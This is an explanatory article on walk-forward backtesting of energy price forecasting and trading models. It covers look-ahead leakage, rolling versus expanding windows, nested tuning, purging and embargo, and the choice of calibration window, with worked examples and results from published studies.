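# Walk-forward testing of forecasting and trading models in energy markets

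## What is an out-of-sample test of an energy market model?

Energy companies, traders and researchers build models that forecast energy prices, and trading rules that turn the forecasts into buy or sell orders. Before risking money on a model or rule, they run a backtest, which simulates how it would have done on past data. A backtest is an out-of-sample test if it scores the model only on data that played no part in building it. A walk-forward test is an out-of-sample test run in chronological order. The analyst fits the model on past data, scores it on the next period, then moves forward in time and repeats both steps until the data runs out.

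### What the models forecast or trade

The price of electricity depends on when it is delivered, because electricity is expensive to store. Hirth (2026), in *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?*, puts the cost of battery cells at around 60 dollars per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 20 cents for natural gas storage and 3 cents for oil storage. Power delivered at midday is therefore a poor substitute for power delivered at six in the evening, and European markets price every quarter-hour of the year separately.

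Each quarter-hour also has several prices, set one after another. The day-ahead auction sets the prices for all delivery periods of the next day at once. Companies then trade the same periods in intraday markets as their forecasts and plans change. If a company delivers or uses a different amount of energy than it traded, the grid operator settles the difference afterwards at the imbalance price, which is calculated with an official formula. In Great Britain, according to *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026), that price depends on renewable output and demand, errors in the forecasts of both, and plant outages, among other things.

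Futures fix a price now for delivery later, or for a cash payment in place of delivery. The most common European power future covers a constant supply of one megawatt through the next calendar year, which contains 35,040 quarter-hours. Nobody trades individual quarter-hours that far ahead. Traders can buy gas and oil today and store them, which ties the futures price to today's price plus the cost of storage and finance. Power has no such tie, and its forward price reflects expected day-ahead prices plus a risk premium. Carbon futures are contracts on emission allowances, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide and costs almost nothing to hold. The difference that matters for test design is that a gas, oil or carbon future has a single series of daily prices, while a power auction sets a whole day of prices at once.

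### One delivery day in time order

The table below uses the example of power for delivery in Germany on a Wednesday. The market stages and times come from Hirth. The right-hand column gives examples of what a trader has learned by each stage.

| When | Market stage | New information by then |
|---|---|---|
| Up to several years before | Futures on the month, quarter or year | Fuel and carbon prices, planned outages |
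| Tuesday 12:00 | Day-ahead auction for all 96 quarter-hours | Weather forecasts from Tuesday morning |
| Tuesday 15:00 | First intraday auction; continuous trading opens | Wednesday's day-ahead prices |
| Tuesday 22:00 | Second intraday auction | Newer weather forecasts |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Third intraday auction, for 12:00 to 24:00 only | Measured output and demand from the early morning |
| Until 5 minutes before delivery | Continuous trading within one grid operator's area | Sudden outages, the latest output |
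| After delivery | Imbalance settlement | Metered volumes |

Until September 2025 the day-ahead auction sold 24 hourly contracts, so studies of earlier years forecast 24 prices a day. About two-thirds of trades in the continuous intraday market take place in the last two hours before delivery. *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (2026) describes how traders react at that stage to more accurate forecasts of renewable output, demand and cross-border capacity.

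Every one of these decisions has its own forecast origin, the moment at which the simulated trader makes the forecast or decision, and its own information set, meaning everything a participant could have known at that moment. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, writes the information set for delivery day *d* as

$$\mathcal{I}_d(\Delta) = \{\text{information available at or before } g_d - \Delta\}$$

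where *g* is gate closure, the deadline for submitting orders, and Δ is the time a participant needs to act on what has arrived. The British day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 on the day before delivery. With a margin of 15 minutes, a wind forecast that appears at 09:40 is too late for it, though in good time for the British intraday auction that closes at 17:30.

An ordinary data file does not show when each value became available. In a file of German data, the row for Tuesday 18:00 holds a day-ahead price, public since Monday's auction, next to a measured wind output that nobody has until Tuesday evening. A trader preparing Wednesday's bids on Tuesday morning can use the price but not the wind output. Using Wednesday's 17:00 auction price to forecast the 18:00 price is equally wrong, since the auction sets both at once.

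Such mistakes are called look-ahead leakage, which means using information in a backtest that was not available at the forecast origin. Alfalah points out that live trading cannot produce it, because a system running at the gate receives only information that is already available. It arises when someone reconstructs the past from a complete archive.

### Fit, error and profit

A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce every price it was fitted on, including a spike caused by a plant failure one winter evening, and still perform badly the next month, when different accidents affect prices. So only its score on unseen data helps show whether it will be useful.

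That score can measure two rather different things. A forecasting test measures error, most often the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss regardless of direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

Here *p* is the actual price, *p̂* is the forecast and *N* is the number of forecasts. *Neural networks in day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2020) averages over the 24 hours of each of 728 test days, so *N* is 17,472 for each market.

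A trading test measures profit, and usually sets it against risk. The common yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{s_r}$$

A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. If the daily returns are independent of one another, that comes to about 1.6 over a year of 252 exchange days. (Power auctions run every day of the year, which would make it 1.9, so a reader needs to know which convention the analyst chose.)

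A forecast with a lower error does not always earn a higher profit. Suppose the price is 40 euros per megawatt-hour at midday and 100 in the evening. One forecast is 70 for midday and 130 for the evening, and another is 70 for both. Each has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 30 euros. A battery operator who follows the first forecast buys at midday, sells in the evening and earns 60 euros per megawatt-hour before losses and fees, while one who follows the second has no reason to trade.

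Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, ran both kinds of test on one problem, a grid battery trading in the German intraday market in 2023 and 2024. Their baseline was a common rule that repeatedly re-optimises the battery's schedule against the orders currently on offer and locks in any immediate profit. Adding price forecasts, so that the battery could wait for better prices, raised simulated profits by up to 27% for batteries that can run at full power for two hours and by up to 42% for four-hour batteries. Profits tended to be higher on days with smaller forecast errors, but they call the relationship between forecasting and trading performance "not straightforward" and argue for choosing the measure of each with care.

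### Why shuffling the data misleads

In most of machine learning, the standard out-of-sample test is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the analyst shuffles the observations, splits them into five groups, fits the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the test set once. Every observation is used for both fitting and testing, which helps when data are scarce. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists less efficient use of data as a drawback of time-ordered tests.

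With hourly market data, though, the shuffle usually puts the hours on either side of a test hour into the estimation data. Wind, demand and price at 15:00 are close to their values at 14:00 and 16:00. A flexible model can then score well by copying the values from the adjacent hours, one of which comes after the test hour.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured how much forecasting skill shuffled cross-validation can show when there is none. Li generated 3,000 random returns and had a model forecast the sum of the next 20 from moving averages of past returns. The model found the most similar observation in its estimation data and copied that observation's outcome. Adjacent observations share 19 of their 20 future returns, so copying a neighbour's outcome gives nearly the right answer. The true correlation between forecast and outcome was zero, but shuffled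 five-fold cross-validation gave 0.32. Splitting the same data into five unbroken blocks gave 0.004. Li also tried removing the observations nearest to each test point. The false correlation fell from 0.34 with nothing removed to 0.07 with a gap of four periods on each side, and disappeared by a gap of about fourteen.

Li chose the set-up to make the effect easy to see, and few real models copy so literally. But overlapping targets are fairly common in energy. They occur whenever someone makes a new forecast of next week's average price each day.

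Unbroken blocks prevent most of the copying, but four of the five models still train on data from after their test block. If an analyst tests a model on October 2021 after fitting it on data that includes November and December 2021, the model's parameters will reflect the price level of the European gas crisis, which no forecaster knew that September. Leaving a gap around the test block does not help, because the whole later period has the same price level. The trader wanted to know what the model would have earned at the time, but the question this test answers is, in Li's phrase, "could this model family have fitted that era".

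On real data, the amount by which shuffling inflates test scores varies. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random with time-ordered testing for models that sort cases into two classes. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Shuffling inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but the effect was close to zero on 92 foreign-exchange datasets. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) found shuffled cross-validation only "mildly optimistic" for day-ahead forecasts of a small solar plant in Porto. That result is probably a poor guide to price forecasting, because solar output has no equivalent of a price crisis.

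Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that shuffling is legitimate for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own past values, provided the model's errors are uncorrelated. Energy price models seldom qualify because they also use weather, demand and fuel prices. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared the methods on 62 real series and three synthetic ones. Cross-validation was usable for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. For real series whose behaviour changes, tests that kept the time order gave the most accurate estimate of later performance. Energy prices since 2021 belong to the second group.

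### Two origins of the method

Forecasting researchers call the time-ordered procedure rolling-origin evaluation, because the forecast origin moves through the series while the forecast horizon stays fixed. Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) examined how to set up the test, and complained that researchers had argued over error measures and the selection of series without formally analysing this question. A single fixed origin yields only one forecast for each step ahead, and its error may be due entirely to the particular weeks that follow. Tashman recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period, and found that few forecasting programs of the time implemented such tests adequately.

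Traders call the method walk-forward analysis, the name Robert Pardo gave it in *Design, Testing, and Optimization of Trading Systems*, published in 1992 (1991 by Pardo's own account). The second edition is *The Evaluation and Optimization of Trading Strategies* (2008). Pardo makes walk-forward analysis the fifth of eight steps in developing a strategy, after optimisation and before trading. Optimisation here means searching for the settings, such as the length of a moving average, that would have earned the most on past prices. Some settings will always come out best, but their profit may be due to accidents of the period, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Pardo's chapter on the method includes the heading "The Cure for Overfitting". Traders follow the same loop as forecasters, except that at each step they re-optimise a rule and record its profit.

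Walk-forward testing takes more work than a single split. *A gradient boosting approach for optimal selection of bidding strategies* (2020) studies how a hydropower producer might choose its daily bids. It warns that a random split may leak information from the "historic future" and suggests testing on later years instead. It also describes refitting the model every day on all the history so far, but does not test this because it would have needed a separate simulation framework.

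### Leaks that survive time order

A walk-forward test is meant to prevent a model from scoring well because it memorised the estimation data or used later data. The estimation window must come before the test period, but that is not enough. Hewamalage and colleagues describe analysts who smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it, so that later values affect every early one. They also describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include summary statistics for the full current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model.

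Inputs measured at the moment being forecast cause the same problem. Khan and colleagues note that many published solar "forecasts" are really estimates that convert the sunshine measured at a given hour into power output at that same hour. Such a model can score very well in a strictly chronological test, but a trader bidding the day before could not run it. Replacing the measurement with a weather forecast solves this only if the forecast was published by gate closure, which the date on an archived file does not guarantee.

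The rolling procedure adds the risk that test data will leak into estimation too early. Each test period joins the estimation data at a later step, so the code must treat the same observations first as unseen and then as known. An indexing error of one day is enough to mix the two, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that outsiders will find it hard to check for this.

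## How is a walk-forward test carried out?

A full walk-forward test includes a validation period between the days used to fit the model (the estimation window) and the days used to score it (the test period). The analyst uses the validation period to choose the model's settings, which are whatever the fitting procedure does not determine, such as the depth of a decision tree or the price gap at which a trading rule places an order.

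### The procedure

Suppose the history has *N* days. The estimation window is *E* days long, the validation period is *V* days, and each round's test period, or test block, is *B* days. After each round, all three move forward by the step length, *s* days, so in round *k* they start $a_k = (k-1)s$ days later than in the first.

| Stretch | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation window | $a_k + 1$ | $a_k + E$ |
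| Validation period | $a_k + E + 1$ | $a_k + E + V$ |
| Test block | $a_k + E + V + 1$ | $a_k + E + V + B$ |

The table describes a rolling window. An expanding window has the same last day but always starts on day 1. The analyst then works through these steps:

1. Before running anything, fix the lengths, the candidate settings and the measure that will decide between them.
2. Fit the model on the estimation window, once for each candidate. Any scaling of the data or selection of inputs is part of this fit and uses the same days.
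3. Score every candidate on the validation period and keep the best.
4. Refit the model with the chosen settings on the estimation and validation days together.
5. Run the refitted model through the test block, one decision at a time, and store every forecast or trade.
6. Move everything forward by *s* days and return to step 2, until too few days remain for a full test block.
7. Join the stored results in date order and compute the error, profit or Sharpe ratio from the joined record.

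Step 4 brings the model up to date. Without it, a model with a 100-day validation period would start the test block with parameters that are already 100 days old. The refit has a small drawback, because the analyst chose the settings for a model fitted to a smaller, older data set and has not checked them on the refitted model.

During step 5 the inputs keep changing while the parameters stay fixed. For example, the forecast for the thirtieth day of the block uses the price from the twenty-ninth. Hewamalage and colleagues, following Tashman, call changing the inputs "updating" and re-estimating the parameters "recalibration". They note that analysts usually recalibrate traditional statistical models at every forecast origin, but retrain machine-learning models only from time to time.

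Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026), in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, followed this sequence for a 7.2-megawatt wind farm. Its trader can sell more or less than the forecast output in the day-ahead auction, hoping for a better imbalance price on the difference. Each round used four months for estimation, one month for validation and seven days for testing, then moved forward seven days. Data from April 2025 to February 2026 gave 22 test weeks. They used each validation month to choose the settings of a model that predicts whether the day-ahead or the imbalance price will be higher. They then chose, based on profit, the confidence level a prediction must reach before the trader departs from the forecast output.

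For a wind farm in western Denmark paired with an electrolyser (a machine that makes hydrogen from electricity), the strategy earned about 7% more than bidding the forecast. Both results assume that the operator knows the exact imbalance price and wind output when deciding how to run the electrolyser. Running the walk-forward loop correctly does not remove this kind of assumption.

### A worked example

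Take 1,000 days of history, with 600 for estimation, 100 for validation, 30 for testing and a step of 30. The number of test blocks is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{N - E - V - B}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 = \left\lfloor \frac{1000 - 600 - 100 - 30}{30} \right\rfloor + 1 = 10$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ten blocks of 30 days give 300 scored days.

| Round | Estimation, rolling | Estimation, expanding | Validation | Test |
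|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–600 | 1–600 | 601–700 | 701–730 |
| 2 | 31–630 | 1–630 | 631–730 | 731–760 |
| 10 | 271–870 | 1–870 | 871–970 | 971–1,000 |

Days 701 to 730 are test data in round 1 and validation data in round 2, and by round 6 they are all in the estimation window.

The available days rarely fill a whole number of rounds. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), which tested models that rank shares, had 1,161 trading days. Each round used 500 days for training, 60 for selection, 20 as a gap and 125 for testing, and started 125 days after the previous one. Four rounds needed 1,080 days and five would have needed 1,205, so 81 days were left over.

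The number of fits depends mostly on how often the analyst re-estimates and tunes the model. With 50 candidate settings, each round of the example takes 50 fits for tuning and one refit, so the ten rounds take 510 fits. If the analyst re-estimates the chosen model every day but still tunes monthly, the test takes 300 refits instead of ten, and the total rises to 800. Tuning every day as well would raise it to 15,300.

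Daily re-estimation is common for power prices. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) moves its window through German prices from 2022 to 2025 one day at a time, forecasting the next 24 hours at each step. Ideally, models would also be refitted daily during validation, because settings that suit a model fitted once and used for 100 days may not suit one refitted every day. In the example, however, this would require 100 fits for each of 50 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 50,000 fits in total. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) describes daily refitting as common in evaluation but not typical in tuning. It refits its online-learning method daily in both, because most of the method's settings depend on the initial and updated windows, but fits its neural-network benchmark only once during tuning.

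### Rolling and expanding windows

A rolling window keeps the amount of data constant. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses one so that a larger sample cannot be the cause if the score changes from one block to the next. In the worked example, the refit in step 4 uses 700 days in every round with a rolling window. With an expanding window, it uses 700 days in the first round and 970 in the last, an average of 835.

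Whether the extra data help depends on the model. Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, compared the two on 47 years of daily US Treasury yields. The rolling window covered 1,044 business days, about four years, and the expanding window started at the same length. For ARIMA, a classical model that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors, the two effectively tied. Three methods that combine many decision trees all did better with the expanding window. For one of them, LightGBM, the average percentage error was lower by between 0.28 and 1.7 percentage points, depending on the maturity of the bond. (Simply repeating the last known yield still beat all three.)

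Old data are probably less useful in power markets, where the rules change. Denmark introduced a new method of activating balancing reserves in March 2025, and imbalance prices behaved quite differently afterwards. Heiser and colleagues therefore used only data from after the change, because an expanding window that reached back to 2023 would have mixed prices formed under the old and new methods.

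A rolling window eventually drops the rare days that are most useful to a model. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested one such model, a quantile regression forest, on a year of British day-ahead prices. The forest builds its range of likely prices from those in the estimation window, so it cannot forecast a price above the highest one there. In hours when the British price exceeded 200 pounds per megawatt-hour, the forest's 90% range contained the actual price 71% of the time, against 12% for a neural network. They attribute the forest's better coverage to the past spikes it retains. The forest loses a spike once a rolling window has moved past it. Their main test used 18 months for fitting and six for validation, with an expanding window as a sensitivity check.

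Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series. They also describe a compromise in which the window expands until it is long enough, then rolls.

### Nested tuning

Choosing settings is a form of fitting, so the analyst has to keep test data out of it too. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, sets out a strict procedure for trading models. An outer loop moves through separate test blocks and measures performance. Within each round, an inner loop fits every candidate on the estimation window and picks the one with the lowest loss on the validation period:

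$$\hat{\theta}_t = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \hat{L}_{V_t}(\theta)$$

Here *t* is the last day of the validation period $V_t$, Θ is the list of candidate settings, and $\hat{L}$ is the average loss over that period after trading costs. The setting with the lowest loss is then applied unchanged to the test block. Wright includes costs because the candidate with the smallest forecast error may trade so often that fees use up its profit.

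Wright's "no-touch" rule prohibits using results from a test block to change the model, select inputs, revise the assumed trading costs or alter the optimiser's numerical settings. An analyst who wants to test the effect of higher costs must list the cost levels beforehand and report the results for all of them. The analyst also fixes the rules for cleaning data in advance, so that someone who finds a large loss in block 4 cannot then decide that the price behind it was an error.

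Wright tested the design on only one month of trading in S&P 500 futures, December 2025, and gives two different figures, 16.0% and 10.9%, for how often the baseline model ran into its trading limits. These results are weak evidence for the design, so the case for it depends on its logic.

Data preparation needs the same separation. Many models require inputs on a common scale, so analysts subtract the mean of each input and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose prices in the estimation window average 40 euros with a standard deviation of 15, but a later crisis raises the mean and standard deviation of the full history to 120 and 100. A price of 70 euros is two standard deviations above the mean when scaled with the data a trader had at the time, but half a standard deviation below it when scaled with the full history, which includes a crisis that had not happened yet.

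Selecting inputs on the whole history does more damage, since it favours inputs that happened to track prices in the test blocks. Heiser and colleagues started from more than 200 inputs and made a new selection in each of their 22 rounds. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source forecasting application, automatically refits the scaling and repeats the selection in every fold, using only that fold's fitting data. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) treats this restriction as the definition of a clean test. Its reference version uses only data from before each test year for tuning and normalisation, and it measures the effect of breaking such rules one at a time.

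Tuning a model's settings once on the whole history turns the test blocks into validation data. If an analyst tries 50 settings on all 1,000 days and keeps the best, that setting ranks first partly because of luck on the test days, 701 to 1,000. Scoring it on those days counts the luck as skill. Re-estimating the parameters in time order afterwards does not fix this, because the settings were still chosen using data from the test days.

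Tuning once is legitimate if the analyst does it before the first test day. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026), which forecasts the electricity use of a university building, compared candidate settings over 90 consecutive daily forecasts. It then kept the chosen settings for a 57-day test, while still refitting each day the models that required it. Settings have little time to go out of date in 57 days. In a test spanning decades, Singh and colleagues chose new settings about every five years, each time using only the first estimation window of the new period.

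### Purging and embargo

Leakage can also occur where one block meets the next. Suppose a model forecasts the price of a gas future five days ahead. To learn from day 690 it needs that day's inputs and a label, meaning the outcome it should have forecast, which is the price on day 695. In round 1 of the example, the refit uses days 1 to 700 and the test begins on day 701. The labels for days 696 to 700 are the prices of days 701 to 705, which belong to the test block. A trader at the end of day 700 does not have those prices, so the analyst must drop the last five days from the estimation data. This is purging. For a forecast *h* days ahead, the refit can use day *t* only if

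$$t + h \le a_k + E + V$$

The boundary between estimation and validation needs the same treatment. The analyst leaves out days 596 to 600 while comparing candidates, then includes them in the refit, because their labels are public by day 700. The analyst must also leave days 696 to 700 out of the validation score. With daily re-estimation, the limit moves forward every day, so a fit on the evening of day 710 can use days up to 705. For power, counting in whole days may not be precise enough, because a trader who bids at noon on Tuesday does not yet have that afternoon's imbalance prices.

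An embargo is a gap in the estimation data after the test block. It matters in cross-validation with unbroken blocks, where the estimation data include days later than the test. If the test block is days 701 to 730 and the model also trains on day 731, an input such as the average price of the previous 20 days is calculated entirely from test prices, so the analyst leaves out some days after the block. A walk-forward test does not need an embargo, because day 731 is not in the estimation data when the analyst scores days 701 to 730. Li's table of validation schemes lists a purge but no embargo for walk-forward tests. Combinatorial cross-validation, which assembles many test histories from different combinations of blocks, also trains on later data and needs both a purge and an embargo.

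Authors use the terms "purging" and "embargo" inconsistently. Wright uses "embargo" for a gap before the test block that is at least as long as the forecast horizon and serves the same purpose as purging. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* also puts its 20-day "embargo" before the test. Its stated reason is that inputs look back up to 20 days, so the first test days would otherwise share input data with the last training days. That overlap alone is not leakage, since a live trader would have the same 20 days of prices. The gap may make the test harder than real trading, because the model cannot use the most recent data.

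The choice of which days to drop for the gap also affects the test record. In *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026) tested a currency strategy by training on one quarter of 2024, skipping the first five days of the next quarter and testing on the rest, so their record lacks the start of every quarter it covers. Dropping the last days of the training data instead would have left no holes in the record.

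### Joining the test blocks

If the step is as long as the test block, the blocks lie end to end and each test day has exactly one result. A shorter step makes them overlap. With a step of 10 days instead of 30, the worked example has 28 blocks and 840 daily results, but these come from only 300 different days. Treating the results as independent would make the score look more certain than it is, and adding up the profits would count most days three times.

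Overlapping test windows are more useful for studying forecast errors. Singh and colleagues forecast the next 15 business days from each origin, then moved the origin forward by five, so most days had three forecasts, each made a different number of days ahead. This design can show how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, provided the analyst reports the errors separately for each number of days ahead.

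A test of a trading rule also has to handle positions that are still open when a block ends. A wind farm's day-ahead sales settle for each delivery period, so little carries over, but a trader may hold a gas future for weeks. Nguyen and colleagues start every test block with no positions, either by running it as a separate session or by closing everything just before it begins, so that no block profits from a position an earlier model opened. They treat the two methods as equivalent, but the recorded profits can differ. Forced closing adds trading costs that a live trader might not pay. A separate session avoids those costs, but it can hide losses unless the analyst values the open positions at market prices on the last day. Carrying positions over the boundary and letting the new model manage them is more realistic if the joined record is meant to show continuous trading.

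Batteries need particular care because resetting their charge between blocks can give the strategy energy it never bought. If the simulation empties a battery by the end of each block and starts the next one with 5 megawatt-hours in store, the strategy receives free energy worth 400 euros at every boundary, at a price of 80 euros per megawatt-hour.

Finally, the analyst should compute ratios from the joined record rather than average them across blocks. Nguyen and colleagues report Sharpe ratios of 3.81, 1.36 and 6.20 for their three test blocks, and a mean of 3.79. Such a mean can differ a good deal from the whole period's Sharpe ratio. Suppose a strategy's daily return above the risk-free rate averages 0.2% in a calm block, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and −0.2% in a turbulent block of the same length, with a standard deviation of 2%. The daily Sharpe ratios are 0.4 and −0.1, which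 average 0.15. Over both blocks together, the average return above the risk-free rate is zero, so the Sharpe ratio is also zero.

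## How much history should each re-estimation use, and how often should it be repeated?

A walk-forward test requires choosing how many days of history to use in each fit and how many days to wait before refitting. Either choice can change the measured error by more than switching to a better model would.

### The trade-off between noise and outdated data

A long estimation window averages out more of the random variation in past prices, while a short one drops data from outdated conditions sooner. Suppose, for example, that a price fluctuated around a constant level until *k* days ago, when the level jumped up by *d* euros. A forecaster unaware of the jump estimates today's level as the mean price over the last *W* days, where *W* is at least *k*.

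Of those *W* days, *k* come from after the jump and *W* − *k* from before it. The older prices are on average *d* euros too low, so the estimate is too low by *d*(*W* − *k*)/*W*, or *d*(1 − *k*/*W*). The daily fluctuations add random error. If they are independent of one another and have standard deviation *s*, the variance of the mean is *s*²/*W*. The mean squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance:

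$$\text{MSE}(W) = d^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{W}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{W}$$

With *s* = 30 euros and a 20-euro jump 60 days ago, a 60-day window has an error of 15 and a 364-day window has an error of about 281. If the jump was only 2 euros, the 60-day window still has an error of 15, but the 364-day window's error is about 5.3, so the longer window is better. The two windows have equal errors when the jump is about 4.2 euros. Windows shorter than 60 days are always worse than the 60-day window here, because they add noise and the 60-day window already has no bias.

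These figures measure only errors in the estimated level. The next day's price also fluctuates, which adds 900 to every figure whatever the window length. After a 20-euro jump, the typical forecast error (the square root of the total) is 30.2 euros with the short window and 34.4 with the long one. After a 2-euro jump, the two are almost equal, at 30.2 and 30.1. A test on a calm year will therefore show little difference between windows that would perform very differently in a crisis.

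The formula describes a model with one parameter. In a regression, the noise term grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so models with more parameters need longer windows.

### Six days or a year

Fezzi and Mosetti (2020), in *Size Matters*, measured how window length affects forecasts of hourly day-ahead prices, using data from 2014 to 2016 for Italy and Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange. Researchers had usually fixed one window for all models, typically between 180 and 365 days. Fezzi and Mosetti compared eleven forecasting methods, from a rule that repeats an earlier day's price to a neural network with 64 parameters. For each method and each hour of the day, they tried windows from a few days up to 350 days, as well as an expanding window. They then chose the window with the lowest error in 2015, used it to forecast 2016, and compared the result with that of a fixed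 300-day window.

The table gives the MAE in 2016 for the tenth hour of the day in Nord Pool, a peak hour, in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Model | 300-day window | Window chosen on 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with 2 parameters | 7.62 | 3.19 (6 days) |
| Regression with 3 parameters | 5.41 | 3.67 (23 days) |
| Regression with 14 parameters | 3.83 | 3.41 (expanding) |
| Repeating an earlier day's price | 4.06 | no window |

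The two-parameter regression forecasts the price from the grid operator's demand forecast alone. It did far worse than repeating an old price when fitted on 300 days of data, but with six or seven days it had the lowest error of all the models in 13 of Nord Pool's 24 hours (the eighth to the twentieth). It has no past prices among its inputs, so it adjusts to a change in the price level only when it is re-estimated. Fitted on six days, it works much like an average of the past week's prices, corrected for demand. The 14-parameter regression takes yesterday's prices as inputs, so it can use a long history to estimate its coefficients.

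At night, when prices are steadier, more complex models did best, mostly with expanding windows. The two-parameter model also did less well in Italy, where it was best in only two hours, while the 14-parameter regression was best in ten, with windows of 250 days or more. Across both markets, choosing the window on 2015 data gave a lower error than the fixed 300-day window in 39 of 48 hours. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 21 of those 39 hours, mostly in Nord Pool, and in none of the nine hours where the fixed window did better.

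### Choosing the window on the test period is a leak

The window that works best in one year can be a poor choice for the next. For the eighth hour in Nord Pool, an expanding window worked best for the 14-parameter regression on the 2015 data, but its error in 2016 was 2.37 euros, while the fixed 300-day window would have given 1.88. An analyst who ran both on 2016 and reported only the better one would show an error about a fifth lower than that of a forecaster who had to choose beforehand. Choosing the window on the test days is look-ahead leakage, as is tuning any other setting on them.

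*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of the field, reports that the same mistake is common in neural network design, where researchers try several numbers of neurons on the test data and keep the best. Trying many window lengths is also a small case of the problem of picking the best performer from many strategies.

Fezzi and Mosetti's summary seems to contain a similar leak in the choice of model. They say they chose both the model and the window for each hour using 2015 data, but for every hour in Nord Pool, the model they list is the one with the lowest error in 2016. For the tenth hour, the 14-parameter regression had a lower error in 2015 than the two-parameter one, at 2.79 euros against 3.21. Choosing it would have given an error of 3.41 in 2016, but the summary reports 3.19. Both figures are below the fixed window's 3.83, so the finding about windows still holds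 for that hour, but with a gain of 0.42 euros instead of 0.64.

As with other settings, the analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the window length on each round's validation period, or once before the test begins. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) uses 728 days after "limited empirical tests" against three shorter windows. Such a comparison is harmless only if it ends before the first test day.

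### Averaging over several windows

Another way to avoid choosing a single window length is to fit the same model on several windows and average the forecasts. *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron, 2018) tested this with windows of 28 to 728 days. The average was more accurate than the forecast from one "optimal" window, and averaging over a few carefully selected windows was better still. According to a seminar abstract by Serafin and Weron (2018), the average usually beats even the forecast from the window that turns out best in hindsight.

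The price jump example shows how this is possible. The table gives the mean squared error for a jump 60 days ago, with *s* = 30 as before.

| Jump | 60-day window | 364-day window | Best single window | Average of the 60- and 364-day estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 euros | 15 | 5.3 | 4.0 (unlimited history) | 6.3 |
| 4 euros | 15 | 13.6 | 11.5 (113 days) | 8.4 |
| 20 euros | 15 | 281 | 14.9 (61 days) | 75 |

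After a 4-euro jump, the average beats any window used alone. It gives each of the last 60 days about seven times the weight of an older day, which no single window can do. After a 20-euro jump, it is much worse than the short window but avoids most of the long window's error. A forecaster who does not know the size of the next jump may well accept that trade-off.

Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2018), in *Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested the idea on six years of prices from each of three markets: Nord Pool, PJM in the north-eastern United States, and Germany with Austria. The table shows the MAE of one type of regression, in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM). The German regression lacks the demand forecast that the other two use.

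| Estimation window | Nord Pool | PJM | Germany and Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 2.05 | 3.37 | 5.13 |
| 364 days | 2.05 | 3.09 | 4.62 |
| 728 days | 2.00 | 3.12 | 4.65 |
| 1,092 days | 1.96 | 3.16 | 4.74 |
| Average over all windows from 56 to 728 days | 1.94 | 3.04 | 4.59 |
| Average over 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days | 1.85 | 2.99 | 4.59 |

Of the single windows shown, three years was best in Nord Pool and one year in the other two markets. These results used prices compressed with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values but also accepts negative prices. Without this compression, the window length mattered more. In PJM, the error rose from 3.38 dollars with 364 days to 4.32 with 1,092, possibly because the longest windows included old price spikes that were more severe than recent ones.

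Averaging forecasts from several windows does not protect against a window that is far too short. With 28 days of compressed PJM prices, some forecasts were so large that their error was effectively infinite, as was the error of any average that included them. Marcjasz and colleagues therefore suggest 56 days as the shortest window. They also found that giving more weight to windows with accurate recent forecasts lowered the error slightly in most cases.

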